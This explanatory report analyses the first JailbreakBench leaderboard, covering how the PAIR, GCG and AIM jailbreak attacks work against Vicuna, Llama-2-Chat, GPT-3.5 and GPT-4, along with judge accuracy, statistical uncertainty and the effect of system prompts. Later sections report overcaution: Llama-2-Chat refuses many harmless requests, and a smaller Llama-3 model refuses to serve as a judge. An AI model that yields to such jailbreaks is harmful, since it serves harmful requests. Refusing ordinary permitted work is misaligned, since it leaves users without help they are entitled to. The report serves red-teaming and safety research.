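# The first JailbreakBench results for Vicuna, Llama-2-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

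## What did the first JailbreakBench leaderboard test, and how?

JailbreakBench is a public benchmark of attempts to make chat models comply with harmful requests. Twelve researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI released it in March 2024 and revised the accompanying paper that October for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The benchmark includes a set of harmful requests, code for running attacks, an archive of attack prompts and a leaderboard. The first leaderboard entries covered three attacks on four models. Anyone can download the weights of Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 run on OpenAI's servers, and outsiders can only send them messages.

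Developers usually train chat models to refuse some requests, for instance a request to write a phishing email. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce content it would otherwise refuse to produce. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the attacker's task as a search. Let $\mathcal{T}^{\star}$ be the set of all sequences of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Let $G$ be the goal, which is the harmful request in plain words, and let $R$ be the model's response. A judge is a classifier that reads the request and the response and returns True if the response counts as a jailbreak. The attacker looks for the prompt $P$ that makes this verdict as likely as possible:

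$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{T}^{\star}} \Pr_{R \sim \mathrm{LLM}(P)}\left[\mathrm{JUDGE}(R, G) = \mathrm{True}\right]$$

The formula contains a probability because chat models normally pick each token partly at random, so one prompt can yield many responses. With the randomness switched off, a prompt has a single response and the task becomes a yes-or-no matter:

$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^{\star} \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P), G) = \mathrm{True}$$

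The leaderboard uses this simpler form. The judge's verdict depends on $G$ and not on $P$, so an attacker who gets an answer by making the request harmless should not be credited with a jailbreak, provided the judge works correctly.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests in the test set for which the judge returns True. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, so each one counts for one percentage point. The attacker submits one prompt per request, or leaves the entry blank if the search found nothing, which counts as a failure. The ASR doesn't account for how many attempts the search took, so the leaderboard also lists queries and tokens per successful jailbreak.

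Chao and colleagues had three complaints about earlier jailbreaking papers. First, the field had no standard way to evaluate an attack. Some papers relied on human labels, others on fixed rules, and others on a second language model as judge. Second, papers computed costs and success rates in ways that could not be compared. Third, many results were impossible to reproduce, because some authors withheld their prompts or code and others attacked commercial models that the vendor kept changing. The request sets had faults too. AdvBench, a popular collection of more than 500 requests, contained several dozen versions of a request for bomb-making help, as well as a request for a music video, which no text model can produce. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark released a month before JailbreakBench, offered common implementations of attacks and defences, but not the prompts those attacks had produced.

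JailbreakBench's main addition was publishing the prompts. For each attempt, it stores an artifact containing the prompt, the response and the verdict, so readers who doubt a verdict can judge the text themselves. The field still needs a common standard. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen prompt sets, including JailbreakBench's, that test whether models refuse to write malicious code. They concluded that refusal rates from different sets measure different things even when they have the same name.

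### Four models, two of them from the same base

The leaderboard tested Vicuna-13B-v1.5, Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 and GPT-4-0125-Preview. The two open models, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, are useful to compare because both descend from Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in July 2023. Vicuna has 13 billion parameters and the Llama model has 7 billion, but most of the differences between them arose after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text.

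Meta left much of Llama 2's safety work until after pretraining. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that they did not remove toxic text from the pretraining data, in which their classifier flagged about 0.2% of documents. They wanted the base model to remain useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and they expected that keeping the text would reduce the number of examples needed for later safety tuning. They also warned that developers should deploy the base models only after significant safety tuning.

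LMSYS, the research group that developed Vicuna, turned the base weights into a chat model through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample replies. The *vicuna 7b v1.5* model card, which describes the whole v1.5 line, lists the training data as about 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. (The figure of 70,000 in *IterAlign* (2024) matches an earlier description of Vicuna.) According to the training appendix of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which the card cites, the team removed some inappropriate or low-quality conversations. The appendix describes no safety stage, and the longest training run took about two days on eight GPUs. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), a survey of safety failures in open models, found no explicit safety steering in Vicuna and quoted the developers'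 admission that their paper "largely neglects safety". Vicuna does refuse some requests, presumably because it learned to from ChatGPT's replies in the ShareGPT conversations.

Llama-2-Chat went through a much longer process, which took several months according to Touvron and colleagues. Annotators first wrote prompts that they thought would draw out unsafe answers, then wrote the safe answer the model should give instead. Their instructions listed styles of attack to try, including role play, false premises, misspelling, appeals to authority and languages other than English. One of the three attacks on the leaderboard uses role play. Another uses computer-optimised strings of characters, which are not on the annotators' list.

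After a few thousand such demonstrations, the team switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People picked the safest of several responses to an adversarial prompt. The team trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. The safety data totalled roughly 100,000 samples, compared with about 900,000 for helpfulness.

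The developers then used safety context distillation. They put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of an adversarial prompt, collected the safer reply, and trained the model to give that reply without the instruction. They kept the new reply only where it scored higher than the old one on the reward model, because the method sometimes made good answers vaguer.

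More than 350 people also took part in red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults, and their findings went back into the training data. For the 7B model, the size on the leaderboard, an expert at first found 1.8 prompts per hour that drew a violating response. After several rounds, the rate fell to 0.45. These rates are for human attackers and may not apply when the attacker is a program.

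*TuCo* (2025), a study of how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's answers, also draws this contrast. It lists safety data as part of Llama 2's tuning and describes Vicuna as tuned only to follow instructions. This report has no comparable account for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Touvron and colleagues say that companies tune closed products like these heavily towards human preferences, often without disclosing how.

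The open models also differed in their system prompts, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. The benchmark gave each open model the prompt its developers had written. Llama-2's prompt instructs the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, and to answer as helpfully as possible "while being safe". It rules out harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content and requires responses to be free of social bias. Vicuna's two-sentence prompt describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and doesn't mention safety. The leaderboard therefore compares the two models' weights and system prompts together, which leaves open how much the prompts matter. *TuCo* instead used Llama-2's system prompt for both models.

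### The hundred requests

JBB-Behaviors, the benchmark's request set, contains 100 harmful requests, ten in each of ten categories. The categories are harassment and discrimination, malware and hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and deception, disinformation, sexual content, privacy, expert advice, and government decision-making. The categories follow OpenAI's usage policies, which is why they include tailored legal or medical advice as well as malware.

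Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of the requests themselves, sometimes using a language model for ideas but not copying its wording. Another 18 come from AdvBench, and 27 from HarmBench and the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 red-teaming competition with overlapping organisers. Because of the problems with AdvBench, the researchers included only requests that differed from one another and that a model could fulfil in text. Each entry holds a short name, the request, its category, and a "target", which is the opening of a compliant reply. One of the attacks depends on this target.

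The final version pairs each of the 100 harmful requests with a benign one on the same topic. The benign requests don't count toward the ASR. They are included because a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, and testing it on harmless requests reveals that. JBB-Behaviors is the smallest of the thirteen sets in Young and Moody's review, the largest of which has 12,662 prompts. Its small size keeps a full run cheap and lets a person read every artifact.

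### Three attacks with very different budgets

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, uses one language model to attack another. The attacker model writes a prompt, sends it to the target, and revises it based on the target's reply and a judge's assessment of that reply. PAIR needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to send messages and read replies, which any customer has. The prompts it finds are in ordinary, readable English.

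In the leaderboard runs, the attacker was Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. For each request, it ran 30 separate lines of attack, or streams, with up to three rounds in each, so it sent the target at most 90 queries. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the benchmark's developers, reports that a successful PAIR jailbreak took an average of 34 seconds and cost only about three cents.

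GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's internals to craft a string of tokens that it appends to the request. It adjusts the string to make a target reply more probable. This target is the compliant opening stored in JBB-Behaviors. GCG finds promising token substitutions using gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the model's output. It tries a batch of candidates, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish.

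Computing gradients requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. It also takes a lot of computing. The benchmark used the default settings of 500 steps with 512 candidates per step and optimised a new string for every request, which makes about 256,000 queries per request, compared with 90 for PAIR. OpenAI doesn't release the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so nobody outside the company can run GCG on them directly. Instead, the researchers took the strings they had optimised on Vicuna and tried them on the two GPT models, which is called a transfer attack.

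AIM is a handwritten role-play template and involves no search. It was the most popular template on Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected such prompts from the public and has since gone offline. The attacker pastes each request into the same text and sends it once, without adapting it to the target, so the whole test set takes 100 queries. The leaderboard's tables list AIM under the site's name, as JBC or JB-Chat, which could suggest the site's whole collection. The label refers only to AIM on the leaderboard, although "JBC" stands for ten popular templates in the PAIR chapter of Robey's thesis.

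### What stayed fixed, and what did not

All four models ran with greedy decoding, meaning they always chose the most probable next token. Each prompt therefore yields essentially one answer, and anyone who reruns it should get the same verdict. However, the test does not measure how often a prompt would work under ordinary random sampling. A prompt that would work one time in three counts as a full success or a full failure, depending on that one answer.

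Even so, Chao and colleagues found that running Vicuna through a cloud provider instead of locally could shift the ASR by one to three percentage points. Responses were cut off at 150 tokens, roughly a hundred English words, so the judge sometimes received only the beginning of an answer. The March 2024 version used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge, and the final version used a larger Llama-3 model.

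The rules also barred attackers from changing the system prompt or prefilling the response (writing its first few words for the model to continue). Anyone running an open model can easily do both, so the leaderboard does not cover everything that someone with the weights could do.

The benchmark accepts any kind of attack within those rules. Each entry is labeled "black-box", "white-box" or "transfer" for its threat model, meaning what the attacker knows and can do. Chao and colleagues called the first release a "version 0" and chose not to restrict the threat model while the field was young. Submissions had to include prompts for Vicuna and Llama-2, but prompts for the GPT models were optional.

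PAIR had the same access to all four models, but GCG had more access to Vicuna and Llama-2 than to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Against the first two, it used the model's weights and had a quarter of a million tries per request. Against the GPT models, it used a string made for a different model. A low GCG score is therefore stronger evidence of resistance to the attack for Llama-2 than for GPT-4.

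## How far apart were the four models?

Each of the three attacks worked on Vicuna for most of the 100 requests, but on Llama-2 for no more than four. The GPT models' results depended heavily on the attack. Chao and colleagues published one set of figures in March 2024 and another in the final version that October.

| Attack | Version | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
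| PAIR | March 2024 | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Final | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | March 2024 | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Final | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| AIM | March 2024 | 79% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIM | Final | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gap between Vicuna and Llama-2 ranges from 56 points (GCG in March) to 90 (AIM in the final version), so the two models were far apart both before and after the revision. But the revision changed which attack looked best against Vicuna. PAIR fell from first in March to last in October, going from 24 points ahead of GCG to 11 points behind.

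PAIR and AIM are less independent than their methods suggest. PAIR's attacker model uses three sets of instructions, based on role play, logical appeal and appeals to authority. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), the paper that introduced PAIR, the role-play instructions accounted for 82 of 88 successful jailbreaks of Vicuna. AIM is also a role-play prompt, so GCG is the better check on whether the gap between the models extends beyond role play. The gap also appears with GCG, although a fourth attack in the final table succeeded against Llama-2 on 90 requests.

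### The judge changed, and probably the runs too

The March judge, Llama Guard, agreed with the majority of human labellers on 76 of 100 examples. It flagged 7% of the responses that the humans did not consider jailbreaks (false positives) and missed 47% of the jailbreaks (false negatives). Llama Guard had the advantage of open weights, which no vendor can alter. GPT-4, the obvious alternative, can give different verdicts on the same text even with a fixed random seed.

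Llama Guard's instructions may explain some of the misses. They list seven kinds of unsafe content, including violence, criminal planning and misinformation, but not tailored legal or medical advice, which is one of the benchmark's ten categories. They also tell Llama Guard to pass any reply that agrees to help and repeats the request without supplying the content.

For the final version, Chao and colleagues compared six judges on a larger set of 300 examples. Three experts labelled 200 jailbreak prompts and responses, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct. The other 100 examples came from XS-Test, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

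| Judge | Agreement with humans | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

The researchers chose Llama-3-70B as the judge because it did about as well as GPT-4 and has open weights. A smaller Llama-3 model often refused to act as a judge. They also wanted few false positives, and accepted that a cautious judge might understate every attack's success.

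Llama-3-70B misses far fewer jailbreaks than Llama Guard and wrongly flags slightly more responses, so it should usually give higher success rates on the same responses. The rates for GCG and AIM on Vicuna rose as expected, but PAIR's rate fell on all four models, which the judges' error rates don't predict.

One possible reason is that PAIR consults a judge while it searches and stops when that judge accepts a response. If the same judge then scores the results, any response it wrongly accepted counts as a success. The PAIR paper used Llama Guard as its judge, and the March runs may have done the same. The final rules forbid attackers to use the benchmark's judge during the search. In the final GPT-4 results, PAIR's judge and the benchmark's judge seem to have disagreed on some responses. PAIR failed on 66 of the 100 requests, and if each failed search had used its full 90 queries, the average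 over all requests would be at least 59. The reported average is 51, so some searches presumably stopped early because PAIR's judge accepted a response that the benchmark's judge rejected.

The query counts also suggest that the researchers ran PAIR again. The March figures average about 49 queries per request on Vicuna, compared with 34 in the final version. GCG always uses every query it is allowed, so its count can't show whether it was rerun. AIM involves no search, and under greedy decoding Vicuna should have given nearly the same 100 answers both times, provided that the wording of the requests didn't change. AIM's rise from 79% to 90% is therefore the closest thing to a measure of the new judge's effect. The other shifts can't be attributed to the judge alone.

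PAIR's scores vary even with the same judge, as a third set of results shows. The current version of the PAIR paper tested the same four models on the same 100 requests, with Llama Guard as the judge, and reported 88% on Vicuna, 4% on Llama-2, 51% on GPT-3.5 and 48% on GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 figure is 25 points below the one from March. PAIR's attacker model generates text partly at random, so two runs with identical settings produce different prompts. The paper also reports two scores for the default setup against Vicuna, 88% in one table and 93% in another. Changing the attacker model has a larger effect. The rate on Vicuna was 69% when GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts instead of Mixtral. A ten-point gap between two PAIR results is therefore weak evidence of a difference between models.

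It might seem possible to correct the March figures using Llama Guard's known error rates. If $p$ is the true success rate, a judge that catches 53% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7% of other responses should report

$$0.53\,p + 0.07\,(1-p)$$

This rate can't exceed 53%, even when every attempt succeeds. The March table lists rates of 58%, 76%, 79% and 82%, so the error rates from the 100 labelled examples can't have applied to the leaderboard's responses.

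### What a jailbreak cost

In March, PAIR needed about 60 queries per successful jailbreak on Vicuna and 2,205 on Llama-2. The Llama-2 figure can exceed PAIR's limit of 90 queries per request if the researchers divided all the queries, including those from failed searches, by the number of successes. With four successes, that would mean 8,820 queries in total, or about 88 for each of the 100 requests.

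The final version instead gives an average number of queries, which is 34 for Vicuna, 88 for Llama-2, 30 for GPT-3.5 and 51 for GPT-4. The effort spent on Llama-2 was about the same as before, but no attempts succeeded, so there is no figure for queries per success. The PAIR paper gives a much lower figure for Vicuna, 10 queries per success, partly because it counts only the searches that worked. Readers who compare these numbers without checking the definitions could wrongly conclude that PAIR had come to need several times more or fewer queries.

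GCG used a fixed budget of 256,000 queries per request, which works out to 320,000 queries per successful jailbreak on Vicuna and roughly 8.5 million on Llama-2 at the final success rates. The PAIR paper reported that GCG took 1.8 hours per request on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. PAIR's searches took half a minute and needed no graphics processor, because PAIR sent its queries to models hosted elsewhere.

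### How much could be chance?

A hundred requests is a small sample. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), a critique of how researchers test model safety, lists small samples among the main faults of the field's datasets. To see how much uncertainty this adds, suppose that the 100 requests are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. The Wilson interval then gives a range of plausible true rates for an observed rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ requests:

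$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

At 95% confidence ($z = 1.96$), PAIR's 69% on Vicuna has an interval of about 59% to 77%, and GCG's 80% has one of about 71% to 87%. The intervals overlap, so the final table is only weak evidence that GCG beats PAIR on Vicuna.

A score of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If an attack works on a share $p$ of all such requests, it fails on 100 in a row with probability $(1-p)^{100}$. The exact two-sided 95% interval ends where this probability falls to 2.5%:

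$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.036$$

PAIR could therefore have scored 0 out of 100 on Llama-2 even if it works on up to about 3.6% of similar requests. Chance could easily explain the change from 4% in March to 0% in the final version, as well as the difference between GCG's 3% on Llama-2 and 4% on GPT-4.

Vicuna and Llama-2 faced the same requests, so we can compare them request by request. In the final version, PAIR broke Vicuna on 69 requests and Llama-2 on none, so wherever the results differed, Vicuna was the model that failed. If the two models were equally easy to break, this would be as unlikely as tossing 69 heads in a row, or about one in $6 \times 10^{20}$.

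These calculations account only for the choice of requests, not for mistakes by the judge or variation between runs of the same attack. Chao and colleagues also picked the requests by hand to fill ten categories, rather than at random. A realistic margin for a single PAIR score is therefore wider than the formula gives, but still far smaller than 69 points.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The GPT results are harder to interpret because OpenAI can change its models or add filters after someone publishes an attack. AIM scored zero on both GPT models in both versions. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI probably patched against the template because it was popular. The PAIR paper supports this to some extent. It tested the ten most successful templates from Jailbreak Chat and found that templates from the site still worked on GPT-3.5, so the model was not immune to handwritten role play in general. It also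 notes that many of these templates use distinctive names, which a filter could catch.

Llama-2 also scored zero on AIM, but nobody could have patched its downloaded weights after the template became popular. So the same score may reflect a specific fix in one model and broader training in another.

The success rate of the transferred GCG strings on GPT-3.5 fell to about 5% soon after the release of the artifacts, although the final table still lists 47%. Chao and colleagues had shared the artifacts with leading AI companies before publication, so a deliberate fix is plausible. The leaderboard records the date of each evaluation, and the rates for the GPT models are hard to interpret without it.

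GCG also had weaker access to the GPT models, which complicates the comparison. The PAIR paper makes a fairer comparison by sending prompts that had worked on Vicuna unchanged to the other three models. Of the GCG strings, 57% worked on GPT-3.5, 4% on GPT-4 and none on Llama-2. Of the PAIR prompts, 52% worked on GPT-3.5, 27% on GPT-4 and 1% on Llama-2. Llama-2 was the most resistant to both attacks. GPT-4 was more resistant than GPT-3.5 to both, but the gap was much smaller with PAIR's readable prompts, so GPT-4 seems to have been especially resistant to strings like GCG's.

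(The 57% is less at odds with March's 34% than it looks. It appears to be a share of the 56 strings that had worked on Vicuna, which makes about 32 of the 100 requests.)

GCG had earlier done better against GPT-4. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), who introduced the attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tested strings built on Vicuna against earlier releases of the GPT models. The better of two strings worked on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 34.5% of requests to GPT-4. When they tried several strings per request and counted any success, the rates were 86.6% and 46.9%. OpenAI's later training may account for much of the fall to 1% or 4% on GPT-4, but the attacks also differed. Zou and colleagues optimised each string on 25 requests and two sizes of Vicuna at once, which favours strings that work widely. Each leaderboard string was fitted to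 one request and one model, over the full 500 steps. Zou and colleagues had found that a long run can make strings transfer less well, because they become too specific to the models they were optimised on.

### Why had GCG done better on Llama-2 before?

The largest disagreement with earlier work is over Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model, so no vendor could have interfered. Zou and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded on 56% of requests with a new string for each request. A single string optimised on 25 requests succeeded on 84% of 100 other requests. JailbreakBench ran GCG on the same model with the same search settings and got success rates of 2% and then 3%.

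PAIR shows no such drop. The current text of the PAIR paper gives 4% on Llama-2, the same as the March leaderboard, but both used JailbreakBench's requests, so this is hardly an independent check. *HarmBench* ran 18 attacks on 33 models with its own requests and its own judge, the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B in the table above. That judge often misclassified harmless XS-Test examples as jailbreaks, so its success rates and JailbreakBench's don't measure quite the same thing. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing how well models withstand attacks, notes that researchers still use a wide variety of automated judges.

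Chao and colleagues describe GCG's results as "slightly lower" than earlier ones, but the drop was large, from 56% to 3%. They attribute it mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

Their own breakdown by source allows a test of the first reason. On the 18 requests from AdvBench, the collection that Zou and colleagues used, GCG reached only 6% on Llama-2, which is a single success. If its true rate on such requests were still 56%, the chance of one success or none would be

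$$0.44^{18} + 18 \times 0.56 \times 0.44^{17} \approx 0.000009$$

or about one in 110,000. The 18 requests may be harder than AdvBench as a whole, because Chao and colleagues dropped its many near-duplicates. Still, they found fairly consistent success rates across the three sources, and harder requests can explain only a small part of the fall.

The stricter judge is a more likely explanation. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success, using human judgment where necessary. Chao and colleagues associate Zou's work with the string-matching judge, which had a false positive rate of 64.2% in their test. But that test included many ordinary answers to harmless questions, which a search for refusal phrases would wrongly count as jailbreaks, so the 64.2% doesn't apply to Llama-2's replies. Two weaker attacks in the 2023 experiment, GBDA and PEZ, scored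 0% on Llama-2 with a separate string for each request, so the researchers evidently didn't count plain refusals as successes. Lenient scoring could have inflated GCG's rate only where its strings produced something other than a plain refusal, such as a muddled or empty answer.

Harder requests and a stricter judge don't explain why GCG's success rate fell so much further on Llama-2 than on Vicuna, since they would affect both models. On Vicuna it fell by about a fifth, from 99% on the 7B version in 2023 to 80% on the 13B version in JailbreakBench's final results. On Llama-2 it fell almost to zero. That suggests the two teams set up Llama-2 differently. Zou and colleagues used each model's default conversation template, while JailbreakBench put Meta's long safety instruction in front of every request to Llama-2.

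## Why did Llama-2-Chat resist, and when did it fail?

In the March 2024 version, Chao and colleagues attributed Llama-2's resistance to Meta's fine-tuning of the model on jailbreaking prompts. The final version omits this explanation from its discussion of the results. The explanation is plausible for AIM and PAIR, because Meta's annotators had practised role play. It fits GCG less well, because the annotators' list of attacks did not include optimised strings.

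The two open models also differed in system prompt and size. JailbreakBench didn't vary these factors separately, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Other researchers have varied them, mostly with different attacks.

Without an attack, Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna both refuse nearly all harmful requests. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, sent all 520 AdvBench requests to the 7B version of each model with its default system prompt. By a count of refusal phrases, Llama-2 failed to refuse 0.2% of the requests and Vicuna 2.5%. Vicuna had therefore learned to refuse plain requests, so the question is why attacks overcame its refusals so much more easily than Llama-2's.

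### How much did the system prompt matter?

*Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) tested both model families with a short system message, a long one, and none. The short message, "You are a helpful, respectful and honest assistant", comes from Meta's default prompt. The long one contained Meta's list of forbidden content and its advice on confusing questions. For each model and condition, the researchers used a program that varies handwritten templates to collect 300 jailbreak prompts, then tried them on the same model under the other two conditions.

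The prompts built for Llama-2-7B-Chat with no message succeeded 100% of the time in that condition and 7% of the time with the long message. The 100% was guaranteed because the researchers had collected prompts that worked with no message. The drop to 7% combines the protection that the long message gave with the ordinary failure of prompts to transfer to a new setting.

Two other results from the same experiments suggest that failed transfer was a large part of it. Prompts built with the long message worked only 36.3% of the time once the researchers removed it, even though removing a safety instruction is unlikely to make a model safer. When they instead reworded the message without changing its meaning, the success rate was 29.3%. Peng and colleagues found similar fragility in JailbreakBench's own artifacts. When they reran the six stored prompts that had worked on Llama-2 in March, only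 four worked.

The prompts built with the short message allow a fairer comparison, because the long message and the empty one were both new to them.

| Model | Long message | No message |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.7% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 57.0% | 89.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 97.0% | 96.3% |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the long message lowered the success rate by 44 points instead of 93. Even 44 may be too high, since a one-sentence message is closer to no message than to a long list of prohibitions. On Vicuna-13B, the model on the leaderboard, the long message did not change the success rate.

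The table varies training, system message and size, but it can't assign each a fixed share of the gap between models, because the shares depend on the order in which we change them. Llama-2-7B-Chat with the long system message and Vicuna-13B with none are 82.6 points apart. Removing the message first adds 44.0 points, about half the gap, then switching to Vicuna's training adds 34.3 and moving to 13B adds 4.3. If we switch the training first, that step adds 67.6 points, moving to 13B adds 15.7, and removing the message then subtracts 0.7. Training's share also depends on the other settings, since the two 13B models differ by only 7 points when neither has a message.

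These comparisons are rough because each model faced its own 300 prompts, but they suggest that the factors interact, with Meta's safety message mainly protecting the models Meta trained. This may be because Meta's context distillation used safety instructions to produce some of the replies that Llama-2-Chat learned from. Other messages can protect Vicuna to some extent. The researchers also searched automatically for better wordings, and the best one cut the success rate on Vicuna-13B to 41.4%. The best message for Llama-2-7B-Chat cut it to 0.4%.

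A very different experiment also found that the system prompt matters more for some model families than for others. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) altered the weights of open chat models to suppress refusal. On 159 HarmBench requests, the altered Llama-2 7B model produced harmful answers 22.6% of the time with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The 7B model from Alibaba's Qwen family did so 79.2% of the time with its default prompt, which is minimal, and 74.8% without it. After further tests, Arditi and colleagues concluded that the wording of the prompts did not fully explain the difference between the families, and that the families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

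Peng and colleagues gave Vicuna Llama-2's prompt, a swap that JailbreakBench didn't try. Their measure, VISAGE, is the average safety of a model as random changes move its weights $\theta$ along a direction $d$:

$$\mathrm{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim \mathcal{U}(-0.5,\,0.5)}\left[100 - \mathrm{ASR}(\theta + \alpha d)\right], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} < 100$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the average leaves out altered models that no longer refuse anything. A higher score means that the model keeps refusing after more damage to its weights. Vicuna-7B scored 77.4 with its own prompt and 81.6 with Llama-2's. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85.3 with its own prompt and 80.7 without any. Giving Vicuna Llama-2's prompt therefore closed about half of the gap between the models. However, these scores come from plain harmful requests, so they don't show how Vicuna would have done against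 PAIR, GCG or AIM with Llama-2's prompt.

### Did size matter?

Vicuna's larger size is probably not the main reason Llama-2-Chat was more resistant. Arditi and colleagues list HarmBench success rates for three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, all with the default system prompt.

| Attack | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 34.5% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PAIR | 7.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |

Neither attack's success rate rises or falls steadily with model size. In the system-message experiments, the 13B models were easier to break than the 7B ones, but those experiments also used different prompts for each model.

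Meta's system prompt may partly explain why GCG's success rate on Llama-2 fell from 56% in 2023 to 3% in JailbreakBench, but it can't be the whole reason, because GCG reached 34.5% in HarmBench on the same 7B model with the default prompt in place. HarmBench used a different judge and allowed responses of 512 tokens, compared with 150 in JailbreakBench, which gave the model more room to produce something harmful. Nobody has tested how much of the remaining difference these two choices explain.

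### Refusing harmless requests too

Llama-2 also refused more than 60% of JailbreakBench's 100 benign requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna. Some are borderline, so a model might reasonably refuse a few. But Llama-2 refused so many that its low ASR is weaker evidence that it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

A ratio makes this more exact. Suppose someone sees only that the model refused a plain request and wants to infer whether the request was harmful. The refusal is informative to the extent that harmful requests draw refusals more often than benign ones do. Since no model can refuse more than 100% of harmful requests, for Llama-2 we have

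$$\frac{\Pr(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful})}{\Pr(\text{refusal} \mid \text{benign})} \le \frac{1}{0.6} \approx 1.7$$

For Vicuna the same ceiling is $1/0.09$, or about 11. A refusal from Llama-2 is therefore weak evidence that the request was harmful, and much of its resistance may come from a readiness to refuse anything on a sensitive topic. (The benign requests share their topics with the harmful ones, so the ratio would probably look better for everyday questions.)

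*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) had already studied this problem in the 70B version of Llama-2-Chat. It has 250 safe questions that contain alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Three of the researchers read and labelled the responses. JailbreakBench later took harmless examples from *XSTest* to test its judges.

| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Safe: full refusal | Safe: partial refusal | Unsafe: full compliance |
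|---|---|---|---|
| With Meta's system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Without it | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |

With the system prompt, the model refused even to say where to buy a can of coke. It fully refused 24 of 25 questions about violence or crime in a plainly safe setting, such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to react to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole question, perhaps because words like "killing" had mostly appeared in harmful requests in its safety data. They couldn't check this because Meta hadn't published the data.

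A model can be safe without frequent false refusals. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe questions but fully refused 6.4% of the safe ones.

In response to such complaints, Touvron and colleagues at Meta recommended no longer using the system prompt by default. Their notice in the Llama 2 code repository said this would reduce false refusals, and gave "overly broad instructions to be cautious" as an example of a cause. JailbreakBench still tested Llama-2 with the old prompt, so its results describe a more guarded setup than the one Meta by then recommended.

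In the system-message experiments, which used jailbreaks, removing the long system message raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 13.7% to 57.7%. In *XSTest*, Llama-2-Chat never fully complied with an unsafe question, with or without the prompt, but those questions were plain requests with no attack, so the results don't show that removing the prompt is safe.

### A fourth attack

The final version of the leaderboard added a fourth attack, which succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama-2, 89% to Vicuna, 93% to GPT-3.5 and 78% to GPT-4. Some of the attack's developers also helped develop the benchmark.

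This changes how we should read the zeros and threes in Llama-2's earlier results. Let $\mathrm{ASR}^{\star}$ be the worst case, meaning the share of requests for which any successful prompt exists. An attack tries only a tiny part of all possible prompts, so for any set of attacks $A$,

$$\max_{a \in A} \mathrm{ASR}_a \le \mathrm{ASR}^{\star}$$

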